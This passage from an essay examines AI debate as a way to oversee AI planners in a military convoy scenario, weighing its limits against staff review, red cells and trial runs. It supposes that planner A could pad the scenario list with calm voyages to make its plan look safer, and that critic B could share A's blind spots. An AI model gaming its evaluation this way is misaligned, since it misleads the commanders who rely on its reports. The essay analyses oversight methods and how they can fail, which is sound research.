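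B can also describe what the failures have in common. It might claim that the plan fails in every scenario where the tanker is at least two days late and the seas are rough for at least ten days. The commander learns more from this than from the number of failures, because it shows what to fix.

B can test all 1,000 scenarios only if each run is quick. If human umpires had to play out each scenario, B might have to choose some at random, and the number of checks needed would depend heavily on how far A's admitted failures fall below 50. If A admits to 30 failures, at least 20 of the 970 successes it reports must be false for the total to reach 50, and about 135 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one of them. If A admits to 49, a single false success would make the claim false, and the staff would have to check more than 900 scenarios for the same chance of finding it. Li and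 colleagues' protocol would let B reject a claim with such a narrow margin as too sensitive.

### What a true claim can leave out

A may be right about all 1,000 scenarios even if the list is bad. If A helps write the list, it can add hundreds of calm voyages to make the plan appear to fail less often. The staff should therefore finish the list before A proposes a plan. That doesn't guarantee a good list, since people in the same headquarters may avoid the same awkward possibilities. Michael Fitzsimmons reviewed the recent history of scenario analysis in the Pentagon and described how uncertainty, complexity and the department's bureaucracy together undermine it.

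Failing in 5% of the scenarios also doesn't mean having a 5% chance of failure, because the staff chose the scenarios for variety, not in proportion to their likelihood. The risk can be higher because the enemy chooses its own move. Suppose the list combines 50 possible enemy moves with 20 sets of weather and port conditions, and the plan fails in 40 of the 1,000 scenarios, so A's claim is true. If all 40 failures come from two enemy moves, the enemy can defeat the plan under any of the 20 sets of conditions by making either move. The staff should ask A for a separate count for each enemy move and focus on the one with the most failures.

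The planners can't settle how to compare different kinds of failure either. The northern plan might fail in 40 scenarios and lose every ship in each, while the southern plan might fail in 60, but only because the ships arrive late. Many commanders would prefer the southern plan even though it fails in more scenarios.

The model may also be wrong, as combat models often are. The staff can run several models and ask A to defend the plan in all of them. This would show whether the result depends on a disputed formula, but it would not reveal something that every model leaves out, such as a merchant ship that secretly refuels the enemy's submarines.

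Building suitable models takes time. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman et al., 2019) recommended RDM to the US Air Force for investment decisions. Participants in the study's workshop worried about whether suitable models existed, how realistic they were and whether the service had enough staff to use them. Leftwich and colleagues thought that even a mostly qualitative first test would take 8 to 12 months. The convoy's staff has about a week, so it would need models and scenarios prepared before the crisis.

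### Plans that are easier to judge

The commander can also change the plan to make it easier to judge. Assumption-Based Planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War, starts by finding the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were wrong. Planners then work out which of those assumptions could prove wrong during the operation, what would give early warning, and how to respond.

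For the southern plan, one such assumption is that the tanker will reach the meeting point by day 16. It needs three days to get there, so it must leave port by day 13. The convoy's ships carry enough fuel for about nine days, so the last day they can safely turn back is day 12, after four days at sea. A could therefore add a rule that the convoy turns back if the tanker hasn't sailed by day 12. The convoy would then return to port on day 16, take a day to refuel, and reach the island by the northern route on day 26.

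The judge no longer has to predict on day 8 whether the tanker will be ready. The staff can check the dates and fuel for the return voyage now, and a port official can report on day 12 whether the tanker has left. The northern route still passes within range of the enemy's missiles, so the commander has to judge that risk too.

A second tanker would also help, though less if the same storm could delay both. An alternative route has to be open when the convoy needs it, so A should have to show that the ships could still switch after the first route failed.

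Early indicators would let the commander check some of A's forecasts sooner. A could state the chance that loading finishes by day 8, that the tanker takes on its fuel by day 10, that it sails by day 12 and that it meets the convoy by day 16. The commander would have four results to compare with A's forecasts by day 16, instead of waiting until day 24 for one. But all four concern logistics, and A could get them right while being wrong about the submarines. Photographs of submarines still in harbour on day 10 would be more relevant, if the staff could get them.

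Monitoring a plan can make it fail much less often. Lempert and colleagues tested the long-range plan of a Californian water agency in 200 possible futures. The original plan exceeded its cost limit in nearly 120. When the analysts added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, the number fell to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage, which failed in 25. A plan with every improvement would have avoided almost all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out. A convoy would probably gain less from monitoring, because water supplies change slowly and no one is trying to deceive the agency about them.

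### The price in speed, surprise and strength

A convoy that turns back on day 12 reaches the island nine days later than one that takes the northern route from the start. The garrison can survive that delay, but it would have only four days of supplies left. In an attack, the same delay might give the enemy time to bring up reinforcements.

Reserves and checks can also reveal the plan to the enemy, which may notice where a second tanker is positioned or see patrol aircraft searching the southern route. In the earlier coin-toss example, the convoy had a 54% chance of success when there was a 20% risk that the enemy would learn its route. If the extra preparations raised that risk to 50%, the chance of success would fall to 45%. The enemy could also exploit the decision point. If it knew that the convoy would turn back without the tanker, it could sabotage the tanker and wait in the north.

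The spare tanker and any extra escorts have to come from another operation, which weakens it. A headquarters that always preferred the plan that was easiest to judge would therefore tend to choose slow plans that use more forces. It might reject a fast plan that would work by giving the enemy no time to react. The commander should add reserves and decision points when they make the operation itself safer, and be more doubtful of them when they only make the debate easier.

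### Other ways to test a plan

Other methods may work better for claims that are too uncertain for the AI planners to settle. Human red cells can question the model and the scenario list. A member might think of the merchant ship that refuels submarines, even if neither AI planner does. But people need days to read a long plan, so a red cell might do better to challenge the scenario list before the debate and let planner B check planner A's results.

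A field exercise can reveal practical problems that nobody included in the model. If the crews practised refuelling in rough water, for example, they might find that it takes ten hours instead of four. But the enemy may see the exercise, and crews who know that nobody will attack them may perform better than they would in war.

The commander could also test the southern route by sending one fast supply ship, which could cross in a week and report back before the convoy sails. Suppose there is an even chance that the enemy is guarding the route, and that a ship gets through 90% of the time if the route is unguarded and 30% if it is guarded. If the ship gets through, the chance that the route is unguarded rises from 50% to 75%. If the enemy sinks it, that chance falls to about 13%. The trial would provide evidence about the enemy that a debate can't produce. But it puts a crew at risk and may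 reveal the route, and the submarines might let one small ship pass while they wait for the convoy.

Finally, the commander could refuse any plan that the staff can't explain. This rule is simple to apply, and the commander can defend the decision afterwards. The theorems don't cover a plan that no amount of study could explain, so a debate would give the commander no better reason to trust one. Debate might help with plans that the staff could understand in a month but has to judge in a day. Refusal makes sense when the commander has a reasonable alternative, but it is harder to justify when the only alternative is to leave the garrison without food. The staff would also still have to check any explanation, because a clear one can be false.

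### Debate without a guarantee

The best argument for using debate anyway is that B's objections can be useful even if no theorem applies. If B says that the tanker is in dock and the port confirms it, the commander learns of a flaw in the plan without having to trust B or know how it was trained. A debate also takes few resources compared with an exercise, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiment the critic's first objection provided nearly all the benefit. The staff would lose some time on false objections, but could limit this by requiring B to name a record or scenario they can check.

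The strongest objection is that commanders will treat a plan that survives a debate as safe. Suppose 20 out of 100 plans have a serious flaw and B finds the flaw in half of them. After the staff rejects those ten, ten of the remaining 90 plans, or about 11%, are still flawed. Now suppose an ordinary staff review would have found 60% of the flaws. The table shows what happens if the headquarters adds the debate to this review or replaces the review with it.

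| Checks on the plan | Flawed plans among those that pass |
|---|---|
| Staff review only | 9% |
| Debate only | 11% |
| Both, if they miss flaws independently | 5% |
| Both, if B finds only flaws that the review also finds | 9% |

In this example, debate helps if the headquarters keeps its staff review and B finds flaws that the review misses. If the headquarters drops the review because the planners have already debated the plan, more flawed plans get through than before. It will be most tempted to do this in a crisis, when the staff has the least time. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scheme, after training, people trust A's output unless B points out a flaw, and no human judges the debate. Without a guarantee, that rule would be dangerous for a headquarters, because B may fail to point out a flaw for the same reason that A made it.

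The headquarters could reduce this danger by not declaring a winner. It would give the commander a list of B's objections, the staff's findings on them, and the claims nobody could check. For the southern plan, the list might show that the fuel and loading figures are correct, that the plan fails if the tanker is late in rough seas, and that nobody knows where the submarines will be. A commander could still read too much into such a list, but would be less likely to mistake it for approval of the whole plan.
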